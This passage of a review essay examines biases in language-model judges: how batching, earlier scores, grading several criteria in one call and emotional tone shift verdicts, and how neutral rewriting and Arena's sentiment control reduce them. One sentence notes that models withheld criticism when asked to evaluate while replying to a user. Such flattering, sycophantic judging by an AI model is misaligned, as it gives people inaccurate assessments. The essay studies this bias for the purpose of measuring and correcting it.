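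The cleanest test of whether shared preferences matter would be to measure the tone preferences of two equally capable models, then have each review its own verdicts and the other's. If shared preferences are the problem, a critic with the opposite preference should catch more of the judge's tone errors than the judge does when reviewing its own verdicts.

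## Grading each item apart from its surroundings

In isolated grading, the judge receives only one item and the instructions for grading it. Other items and earlier scores can't affect the verdict because they aren't in the prompt, whereas a judge that is warned to ignore them still has to read them. But the item's own tone can still affect the verdict, and nobody seems to have tested whether emotional text in one item affects the verdict on the next.

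### What can be separated

Suppose a teacher wants a model to mark 25 essays on five criteria. The cheapest way is a single prompt with all the essays and all the criteria. The strictest way takes 125 prompts, each with one essay and one criterion. Between these extremes, the teacher can decide whether to keep out each of the following:

- the other essays
- marks the judge has already given
- metadata, such as an attempt number or an earlier examiner's mark
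- the surrounding conversation, such as a note from the student
- the other criteria

To isolate each essay, the software has to start a new prompt and leave out the unwanted text. Telling the judge to "mark each essay independently" doesn't isolate anything, because the model still reads the whole prompt.

### Twenty-five items in one prompt

Developers often put many items in one prompt, known as batching, because they then pay for the instructions only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether a verdict in such a batch depends on the other items. They gave five small open-weight models (4 to 9 billion parameters) three tasks, with 2,000 items each:

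- **Harm:** rate a social-media comment on a five-level scale. From level 2, which covers insults and harassment aimed at a person, the comment counts as harmful.
- **Grading:** compare a student's short science answer with a reference answer and mark it correct, partial or incorrect. The decision is whether it is correct.
- **Stars:** give a Yelp review one to five stars. The decision is whether it gets at least four.

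Each model judged every item alone, then in batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar randomly divided the items into batches three times, so each item had three different sets of neighbours. They always used the model's most probable output, which removes most of the usual variation between runs.

One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." A human grader marked this correct, and so did Qwen3-4B when it saw the answer alone. In two of the three batches, the model marked the same answer partial. It gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 85% every time, so its confidence did not reveal the inconsistency.

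Any small change to a prompt can alter some verdicts, so as controls Xie and Alanwar renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise from the hardware. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed with a new random batch, followed after the slash by the percentage that changed under the control with the largest effect.

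| Judge | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 / 6.2 | 11.7 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0 / 4.4 | 10.7 / 4.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7 / 5.9 | 21.7 / 8.4 | 3.5 / 2.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 / 6.5 | 15.6 / 8.0 | 2.9 / 1.3 |

On the harm and grading tasks, putting an item in a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the strongest control. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on these tasks, 4.2 to 9.1 points more than the controls. The main experiment didn't include any of the large proprietary models that many evaluators use.

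Star ratings were much more stable, probably because most reviews make their rating obvious. The effects of emotional context were similar, in that it barely changed a loan decision with a fixed threshold but changed answers to open moral questions a lot.

Smaller batches helped only somewhat. With fifty items per prompt, 12% to 23% of decisions on harm and grading differed from decisions on the same items judged alone. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% still differed.

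### Why accuracy barely moved

Batching had little effect on the usual measure of quality. Xie and Alanwar compared the judges' ratings with human labels using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and grading. Someone who checked only AUROC would probably approve batching.

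The reason is that two sets of verdicts can contain equally many errors on different items. Suppose a judge marks the same 100 answers in two different batches and makes 25 errors each time, 18 of them on the same answers. Its accuracy is 75% both times. But seven answers were wrong only in the first batch and seven only in the second, so 14 verdicts changed. In general, if e_A and e_B are the two error rates and e_AB is the share of items that are wrong both times, the share of changed decisions is

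F = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

If the error rate is 25% both before and after, anywhere from 0% to 50% of the decisions could have changed. The change matters a great deal to the 14 students.

AUROC also doesn't measure a shift in strictness, because it depends only on how the judge ranks the items. Gemma 4 E4B flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them alone and 31% when it graded them in batches, yet its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

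There is a further reason why small disturbances change so many decisions. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as an underlying score that is either above or below a threshold. Let D be the share of the variation in these scores that comes from the batch. If half the items are above the threshold and D is small, the share of decisions that change between two batches is about

F ≈ √(2D) / π

When the batch accounts for 1% of the variation, about 4.5% of decisions change. When it accounts for 10%, about 14% change. AUROC falls roughly in proportion to that share, so a batch effect too small to noticeably lower AUROC can still change many decisions.

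The same problem could hide tone bias. If emotional text nearby raised some essays' scores and lowered others', a comparison with human marks might not reveal the bias.

### Why voting doesn't fix it

A popular remedy is to judge a batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this with the five smaller models. Voting over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips (decisions that changed between two random batches). Voting over nine orders, which takes nine times as much computation, still left 52% to 60% of them.

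Part of the reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. Order and position explained most of the difference between batches, but the choice of neighbours explained 11% to 22% of the variation, which reordering can't remove. Majority votes also reduce noise slowly. Xie and Alanwar's model predicts that even if the choice of neighbours had no effect, a majority vote over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips.

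Taking a majority vote over batches with different neighbours doesn't reproduce the verdicts items get when graded alone either. Verdicts from a single random batch differed from those on 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions, and the majority verdicts from fifteen batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%. Batching therefore adds noise and also shifts the verdicts on many items in a consistent direction.

Grading each item alone is fairer because the verdict doesn't depend on the item's neighbours, but the verdict can still be wrong. When the lone verdict differed from the majority verdict across fifteen batches, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

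### How a neighbour affects a verdict

A model can be influenced by the text of neighbouring items or by the verdicts it has already written. To separate the two, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict, replaced part of the preceding text and looked at how the verdict probabilities changed.

Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Some of the edited prompts contained verdicts that didn't match the texts, and this mismatch may itself have changed some decisions.

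So a despairing essay could affect the next essay's mark either through its text or through the low mark the judge might give it.

Earlier verdicts can also bias a judge that receives items one at a time in the same conversation. *AMEL* (2026) tested this on code review, content moderation and nutrition. The judge saw an item either in a fresh conversation or after a series of turns whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier turns moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and by about twice as much for items the model was unsure of. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, so clearing the conversation every fifty items would help little. *AMEL* recommends starting a fresh conversation for every item or, failing that, mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no".

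### What isolation costs

Isolation sounds expensive because the judge has to read the instructions again for every item. Providers reduce this cost by storing the start of a prompt, which is called caching, and charging less when later prompts begin with the same text. Let S be the length of the shared instructions in tokens, L the length of an item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of reading stored text as a share of the normal price. The cost per item, in tokens at the normal price, is then

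isolated with caching: cS + L

batched without caching: S/k + L

With 1,000 tokens of instructions, 200-token answers, batches of 25 and c = 0.1, isolation costs the equivalent of 300 tokens per answer and batching costs 240. Without caching, isolation would cost 1,200. The formulas leave out the judge's output and the one-time cost of storing the instructions.

According to Xie and Alanwar, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price or less for stored text, as does OpenAI for its recent models. Both companies store text only if it is at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model. All the shared text also has to come before the item.

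### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A system that revises text until it passes may show the judge each new draft and the previous draft's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score influences the next one. Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number just seen, even an irrelevant one.

Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a text needed at least 4 to pass. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also labeled the text as a revision and included its attempt number and an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew this score at random and kept it below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

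The extra lines lowered the average score for seven of the eight models by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 usually gave a score of 5 without the metadata and a score between 4 and 5 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Just calling the text a revision lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80. The prompts with an earlier score also contained an attempt number, so the study can't isolate the score's effect.

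The judges' behaviour was arguably sensible, since they had no indication that the score was random, and a genuine earlier score is evidence about a text. But a second score is usually meant to provide a second opinion, and if the first score pulls it closer, the system counts the first opinion twice.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two prompt changes with GPT-4.1. One told the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores and revision details. They tested these on one summary and on 219 messages from a compliance system, where the metadata contained a wrong label instead of a low score.

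| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Accuracy without wrong label (%) | Accuracy with wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | 76.3 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

Reasoning increased the effect of the metadata on the summary's score from 0.43 points to 0.63. The warning barely changed the effect, which was 0.46. It raised the score with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the score without metadata by about as much. An evaluator therefore has to test a warning both with and without the distracting text to know whether it works.

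The warning did work on the compliance messages, where accuracy was the same with and without the wrong label, although the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 5 points. Removing the metadata is safer than either prompt because its effect doesn't depend on the model or the task.

The original classifier had mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these labels when it was given only the message, but only 25 when it was also given the wrong label. For a second opinion, it may be better to have the judge grade the item again without its first verdict, and then compare the two verdicts.

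### Several criteria in one call

When a judge marks grammar, argument and evidence in one call, its earlier marks can influence the later ones. A good or bad overall impression can also influence all three, which is called the halo effect.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in twelve judges that scored 977 Portuguese essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Good writers tend to do well on all five competencies in the rubric, so some correlation between the marks is legitimate. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of each competency, then measured the remaining correlation.

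The average was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. This difference is consistent with Sunkavalli's preregistered hypothesis that the judges would show more halo, but the human figure came from English essays graded with a different rubric.

Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and put everyone into the same statistical model. The direction reversed:

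| Essay set | Judges, median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans. Their marks hadn't changed, so the measure must depend heavily on who else is in the model. Sunkavalli considers the comparison between judges and humans unresolved, and points out that the second test wasn't in the registered plan and might never have happened if the first had given the opposite result.

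There is evidence outside this comparison that separate calls help. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in its own call, the halo fell for five of them, and the median on the same essays dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. The remaining halo could come from the essay, since every call still contains the whole text. An angry tone could lower the mark for evidence in one call and the mark for grammar in another.

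There is also some evidence that grading items separately makes marks more accurate, which less halo alone doesn't guarantee. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part and the middle of the rubric. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Accuracy here means agreement with labels chosen by a vote of three stronger language models.

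### Ratings made alone, in sequence and together

Other items can also be useful to a judge, because they show what the scale has to cover. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, give the clearest demonstration, though their study concerns ratings of feelings and not grading. They asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, gave these ratings in three ways:

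- alone, with a separate prompt for each amount
- in sequence, with the model's earlier ratings in the prompt
- jointly, with all the amounts in one prompt

Marks and Vollberg describe the strength of the rating as β × xᵖ, where x is the amount and β sets the overall scale. If p is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If p is 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by only about 15%.

For the two models, p was between 0.16 and 0.20 when they rated amounts alone, about 0.34 to 0.56 when they rated them in sequence, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated them jointly. When rating amounts alone, the models rated even small wins as very pleasant, which left little room to rate larger wins higher. A second experiment, about rises and falls in share prices, showed the same pattern. Joint rating also changed the format of the reply, which might explain some of the difference, but the sequential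 ratings kept the original format and still moved in the same direction.

In Xie and Alanwar's study, the larger models put many comments on the same level of harm when they judged each one alone. Judging comments in batches raised these models' AUROC on that task by 0.011 to 0.057. If judges that grade quality behave similarly, isolated grades might bunch together and hide real differences.

An evaluator could keep some of the benefit of comparison by including the same few graded examples in every prompt. The examples would still influence the verdicts, but every item would be graded alongside the same ones. Writing the examples in a neutral tone would be sensible.

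Pairwise comparison, which rates just two answers together, can exaggerate small differences between them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared separate scores with pairwise choices. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, and neither judge scored one group of answers significantly higher than the other. The same judges still picked winners when they had to choose, and on many questions the winner changed between runs.

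*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) made answers more assertive, more sycophantic or longer, and told the judges to assess only whether each answer followed its instructions. The changes flipped more pairwise choices than separate scores, which often stayed identical.

Separate scoring doesn't always protect against tone bias, though. When Lee and colleagues tested judges' sensitivity to hedging, Llama 3 70B was much less sensitive with separate scoring than with pairwise comparison, but GPT-4o was more sensitive. Both formats are therefore worth testing with the judge one plans to use.

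### Where isolation fails

Grading an item alone can't remove the item's own tone. The six models that reviewed conference papers graded one version of one paper at a time and still rated confidently worded versions higher.

Grading each item separately also doesn't remove the standards and associations a judge learned in training. Sunkavalli's judges scored each ENEM essay in its own call, yet the average scores of the strictest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points out of 1,000. If a judge has learned to associate gloomy writing with poor work, grading each essay alone doesn't correct that bias.

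Written instructions may not replace those standards. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to classify requests as safe or unsafe under different policies. The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they had already learned a similar policy in training. One policy change should have altered more than 15% of verdicts on a multilingual set, but only about 5% changed. The judges adapted more than twice as well when the prompt called the categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety. An instruction to ignore tone might have a similarly limited effect, especially if the judge's training rewarded a pleasant manner.

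Some items can't be judged without context. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know from training. Short explanations of these terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of flagged requests that are actually unsafe. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, but Qwen3 did slightly worse. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms.

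So how much removing context harms grading depends on the information the judge already has. Keeping irrelevant explanations seemed to do little harm, since mismatched ones caused no notable fall in F1. But this is weak evidence, because verdicts can change while F1, like AUROC, stays stable.

Emotional context is sometimes necessary too. A judge needs a grieving user's message to tell whether the reply is compassionate, but it can often check the reply's facts without it. With separate calls, the evaluator can include the message for the compassion mark and leave it out for the accuracy mark. Separate calls also avoid asking the judge to evaluate while it replies to the user, a situation in which models withheld criticism. If the accuracy check needs a fact from the message, a model can restate the message without its opinions and emotional remarks.

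### The missing experiment on emotional carryover

The batching studies show that neighbouring items can change a verdict, but they don't show that emotion carries over from one item to the next, because none of them varied the neighbours' tone. Some of the comments in the harm task contained hate speech, but Xie and Alanwar shuffled them at random and didn't compare hostile neighbours with calm ones.

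An emotional effect from one essay could raise or lower the next essay's mark. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and recorded outcomes of earlier cases separately. Strong facts in earlier cases counted against the current case, while the recorded outcomes had the opposite effect. Similarly, a despairing essay might make the next one seem better by comparison, while the low mark given to the first might lower the next mark. If both happened, the effects could cancel out on average and still change individual marks.

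An experiment could settle this as follows:

1. Choose 2,000 answers as targets and give each one 24 neighbours.
2. Write a despairing, a cheerful and a neutral version of every neighbour, with the same content and length.
3. Judge each target with each set of neighbours, without changing its position or the neighbours' order.
4. Repeat the neutral version to measure random variation, and judge each target alone.
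5. Compare how many targets pass in each condition, and how many individual verdicts change.

A sample this size could detect quite a small effect. If 200 verdicts changed at random when despairing neighbours replaced neutral ones, the number of passes would typically move by about 14 (the square root of 200), or 0.7 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 40 passes, or 2 points.

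Editing the judge's output partway through, as Xie and Alanwar did, would show whether the effect came from the neighbours' tone or their marks. If the marks were held fixed, any remaining difference in an item's grade between despairing and neutral neighbours would have to come from the neighbours' text.

Grading each item in isolation would stop emotional carryover between items, because the neighbouring items would no longer be in the prompt. The experiment isn't needed to show this. But nobody knows whether there is enough carryover to justify the extra cost on these grounds alone.

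## Removing tone outside the judge by rewriting answers or adjusting scores

An evaluator can reduce the effect of tone without relying on the judge to ignore it. In neutral rewriting, another model restates the answer in plain words, and the judge grades only the restatement. In statistical adjustment, the judge grades the original answer, and the evaluator then corrects the scores for the average effect of tone. Both methods can also remove something that deserved credit. Few researchers have tested either one against emotional tone in LLM judging.

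### The rewriting pipeline

Neutral rewriting takes four steps:

1. A rewriting model restates the answer without emotional wording but keeps its claims.
2. A checking model compares the restatement with the original and lists any differences in content.
3. If a difference could change the grade, the software requests a new restatement or sends the answer to a person.
4. The judge receives the question and the restatement, and never sees the original.

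Rewriting can completely remove differences in tone between very short answers. "Wonderful news: 0.9 is greater than 0.11!" and "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11" both become "0.9 is greater than 0.11", and a judge can treat identical texts differently only by chance. Rewrites of longer answers will usually still differ a little in wording.

The check matters because some words carry both tone and content. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to identify a mushroom from a photo, and the chatbot answers, "What a gorgeous find! It looks like a chanterelle, but I can't rule out a poisonous lookalike from a photo." A good restatement would be, "The mushroom looks like a chanterelle. A photo cannot rule out a poisonous lookalike." But the rewriting model might write, "The mushroom is a chanterelle," because it treats the caution as nervousness.

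A check that compares only names and numbers would pass this version, because both texts name the same mushroom. If the mushroom is poisonous, the judge will fail the answer for a dangerous claim that wasn't in the original. If it is a chanterelle, the answer may get full marks for accuracy but lose credit for the sensible warning in the original.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) includes prompts that guard against this. The rewriting prompt tells the model to preserve every claim, "including its strength and certainty". The checking prompt asks separately about certainty, amounts, dates, the order of events, who was responsible, whether something happened, and what the writer is asking for. It also asks whether each difference could reasonably change the decision. Priest used the checking prompt to audit a sample of rewrites, but an evaluator could run it on every answer.

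### How much to remove

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, designed a light and a heavy rewriting scheme to test whether software could tell if the idea in a peer-review sentence came from a person or a language model. They had GPT-4o strip stylistic clues from the AI-written sentences.

The light scheme, style neutralisation, keeps the criticism but removes first-person phrases, emphatic adjectives, formal openings, hedges and informal punctuation. The heavy scheme, content canonicalisation, then reduces the neutralised text to a plain statement of 12 to 18 words, without recommendations, comparisons or value judgements. For example, advice that the authors should add ablations (experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributes) becomes a statement that the paper has no ablations.

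The table shows how many sentences contained each feature, as a percentage, in the set of reviews written with GPT-4o.

| Feature | Original | Style neutralisation | Content canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "may" | 23.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| First-person words such as "I" | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passive voice | 13.9 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Emphatic adjectives | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Suggestions | not measured | 21.0 | 16.5 |
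| Words of negative criticism | not measured | 13.0 | 7.7 |

Hedges almost disappeared because both prompts instructed GPT-4o to remove them. Removing them made sense for Zou and colleagues, since hedging can reveal who wrote a sentence, but in grading it would turn the cautious mushroom answer into the reckless one. Neither prompt is safe for grading unless the evaluator deletes that instruction.

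GPT-4o also didn't follow the prompts fully, since some of a rewriting model's own stylistic tendencies persist despite explicit instructions. The heavy scheme forbids suggestions and the passive voice, but suggestions remained in 16.5% of sentences, and the passive voice was more common than after the light scheme.

For essays and explanations, the light scheme without the rule on hedges seems the better starting point. The heavy scheme could suit short factual answers, where the judge only compares one claim with a reference. The heavy scheme would work poorly for grading peer reviews, since a helpful recommendation is part of what makes a review good.

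### System 2 Attention

The idea of having a model clean up its own input dates back to at least November 2023, when Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), both at Meta, proposed it in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* as a remedy for irrelevant text and opinions in prompts. They argued that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the different parts of its input, gives some weight to nearly everything in the prompt, including material that should have no influence. They took the name from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

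Let x be the original prompt. The method has two steps:

1. The model rewrites x as x′, leaving out the parts that could mislead it.
2. The model answers x′ without seeing x.

For prompts containing opinions, the instruction in step 1 was to extract the part of the user's text that is "unbiased and not their opinion" and to state the question separately. In one example, a user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." Llama 2 70B agreed and invented a history of Depp in the band. After the rewriting step removed the guess, the same model correctly named Keanu Reeves.

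Weston and Sukhbaatar tested the method with Llama 2 70B on three tasks:

| Task | Original prompt | System 2 Attention | Prompt that never had the extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with the user's opinion added | 62.8% correct | 80.3% correct | 82.0% correct |
| School mathematics with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic | 51.7% correct | 61.3% correct | not given here |
| Comments on an argument the user likes, dislikes, wrote or didn't write | baseline | 57.4% more objective | less objective than System 2 Attention |

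On the trivia questions, rewriting recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the opinions. With the original prompt, the model did better when the user suggested the right answer than when the user made no suggestion, but rewriting removed that advantage.

The result for comments is harder to interpret. GPT-4 rated the sentiment S of each comment from −5 to 5, and the objectivity score was 5 − |S|, so a neutral comment got the top score of 5. A harsh comment on a terrible argument would score low, even if it was fair. System 2 Attention also scored higher than prompts that had never contained an opinion, and removing opinions can't explain that gain. A more likely cause is the prompt for the second step, which also asked for an unopinionated reply.

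None of the three tasks involved grading or an emotional user. For an LLM judge, the method is most relevant to emotional material around the answer, such as a note that mixes a plea for sympathy with a fact the judge needs. Only a rewrite can drop the plea and keep the fact, since isolated grading would leave out the whole note.

Weston and Sukhbaatar also described a variant that gives the model both the original text (x) and the rewritten text (x′). This protects against the rewrite dropping something important, but it puts the misleading text back in the prompt. A judge that sees an angry answer beside its neutral restatement can still react to the anger.

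A later paper, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), compares original, summarised and filtered context for questions that draw on several passages. The filter measures each sentence's influence on the model's output and keeps the influential ones. This would be risky for a judge with tone bias, because the filter could keep an emotional sentence that influences the judge through its tone rather than its content.

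### Direct tests of rewriting

Priest's study comes closest to directly testing neutral rewriting, although its models decided complaints instead of grading answers. Models were told to rewrite real complaints to US financial companies without changing the facts. They rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which combined stereotypes of age, education, social class and type of neighbourhood. The models deciding the complaints then assigned no action (0), a correction without payment (1) or a payment (2).

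In the test of the remedy, GPT-4o mini rewrote all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, neutral, polite English, with the events in chronological order. GPT-4o mini and Jev, a typed decision model that returns a probability for each outcome, each decided the cases with and without this rewriting.

With GPT-4o mini, college-educated styles scored 0.031 higher than high-school styles on the 0-to-2 scale. Neutral rewriting reduced this gap to 0.002 and the gap between high and low social class from 0.024 to 0.003. The original gaps were small, and a repeat with new decisions on 100 of the complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions.

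With Jev, the same rewrites reversed two gaps. Older styles scored 0.015 higher than younger ones before the rewrites and 0.012 lower after them. College-educated styles went from 0.008 higher to 0.007 lower. A rewrite that removes one model's bias can therefore give another model the opposite bias, so an evaluator needs to test the rewrite with the judge that will do the grading. GPT-4o mini may also have had an advantage because it was reading its own prose.

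The rewriting removed differences in emotional intensity more fully than differences in vocabulary. The assumed writer explained 17% of the variation in emotional intensity between versions of a complaint before rewriting and 2% afterwards. For vocabulary, the share fell from 72% to 32%. This is encouraging for emotional tone, but most of the emotion in these texts presumably came from the complaints themselves rather than the assigned styles.

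Rewriting the complaints neutrally didn't make the deciding models less responsive to the facts. Priest also made versions of 200 complaints that either added a documented bank error or blamed the customer. After rewriting with GPT-4o mini, the difference in outcome between these versions was 99% of its size before rewriting. With Jev, it was 102%.

However, rewriting barely made individual decisions more consistent. With GPT-4o mini, two versions of the same complaint differed by 0.147 points on average before rewriting and 0.138 after, a change that could be chance. With Jev, the average difference went from 0.084 to 0.085. Priest's explanation is that a neutral rewrite is also a new paraphrase. The 36 versions don't all end up with the same wording, and the deciding model still reacts to the differences.

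Priest also had GPT-4o mini write each complaint in three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) and averaged the decisions. This reduced the average difference between versions by 18% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for Jev. Part of this reduction comes from averaging three decisions. Taking a majority vote on whether to pay the customer had little effect. For GPT-4o mini, the probability that two versions got different results fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

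Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared 150 of the neutral rewrites with their source texts to check whether the facts had changed. At least one model reported a change that could affect the outcome in an estimated 6.5% of rewrites, and both did in 0.2%. The models detected 99% and 98% of deliberate changes to important facts. But on the 36 styled versions, where any changes were accidental, they agreed little more often than chance (kappa 0.16). A dropped hedge is more like the accidental changes, so one checking model probably isn't enough when certainty affects the grade.

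Rewriting answers in a style that isn't neutral may also reduce bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference score fell from 8.4% to 5.9% when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote its answers in a humorous style, and the 72B version's score fell from 2.0% to 1.2%. The rewriting weakened the bias but didn't remove it, perhaps because some of the preference was for the content.

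Nobody seems to have run the obvious test for tone bias, which is to apply Priest's design to answers. A researcher could take cheerful, sad, angry and fearful versions of the same answers, have a model rewrite them all in a neutral tone, and compare how often the judge's verdict changes with and without the rewriting. Rewriting the unemotional originals the same way would show how many changes come from paraphrasing alone.

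### When neutral wording is the wrong choice

Before removing a feature, it helps to check whether people share the judge's preference for it. Soumik did this for markdown formatting and found that human annotators preferred the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Soumik therefore recommends either putting all answers in the same format before judging or telling the judge to disregard formatting. An evaluator could likewise ask people to compare emotional and neutral versions of some answers.

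In some tasks, people will clearly prefer the emotional version of an answer. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, studied the grading of role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a fictional character. Their annotators ranked emotionally flat responses lower. Rewriting the responses in a neutral tone would make them all flat and remove much of what the annotators were grading.

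Priest points out that emotion can also be evidence, because distress in a complaint can show that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to notice this. The neutral rewrites scored 0.14 lower for emotional intensity on a scale from 0 to 1. They also scored 0.38 higher for formality, although the prompt asked for plain English, so rewriting introduced a new style. Priest recommends using the rewrite only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review.

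Each rewrite used a modest number of tokens, about 390 of input and 220 of output, which is roughly as many as the decision itself. Checking every rewrite with two models would use considerably more.

### Arena's sentiment control

Statistical adjustment corrects the scores without rewriting the answers. The best-known example for tone comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard is based on these votes, not on an LLM judge's verdicts. In 2025 Arena introduced sentiment control, which estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same tone.

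It extends a method that *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced to control for length and for markdown headers, bold text and lists. Arena added the number of emojis and a five-level tone label, from very negative to very positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the tone labels, with instructions to classify only the chatbot's style and to ignore whether the subject of the conversation was happy or sad.

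The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. With one term for tone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

- β_A and β_B are the strengths of models A and B.
- z is the difference in tone between their answers.
- γ is the effect of tone on the vote.
- σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

With the term γz added to the ordinary model, β describes a language model's strength when both answers have the same tone (z = 0). Other features, such as length, get their own terms. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the total, so 500 tokens against 520 gives −0.02, while 20 against 40 gives −0.33. Software then finds the strengths and effects that best fit all the recorded votes.

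Suppose z is 1 when A's answer is cheerful and B's is neutral, and 0 when the tones match. In this invented example, A is usually the cheerful one:

| Tone of the answers | Share of comparisons | A wins | Value inside σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful, B neutral | 80% | 59.9% | 0.4 |
| Same tone | 20% | 45.0% | −0.2 |

When the tones match, γz is zero, so β_A − β_B = −0.2. In the other comparisons, β_A − β_B + γ = 0.4, so γ = 0.6.

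A wins 56.9% of all comparisons and would rank above B on an ordinary leaderboard. After the adjustment, A ranks below B because it loses more often than it wins when the tones match.

Multiplying by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts this to leaderboard points, where a lead of 400 means ten-to-one odds of winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, uses this conversion. In this example, A's lead of 48 points becomes a deficit of 35, and a cheerful tone is worth 104 points.

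Arena's real rankings also changed after the adjustment for style, sentiment and emojis. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive style, fell, while Claude 3.7, which was more neutral, rose noticeably. The earlier control for length and formatting had lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

Arena's voters preferred very positive answers to neutral ones 64% of the time and to negative ones 78% of the time. They also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants hostility. A single γ for each tone averages over these requests and ordinary questions, so it can be wrong for both.

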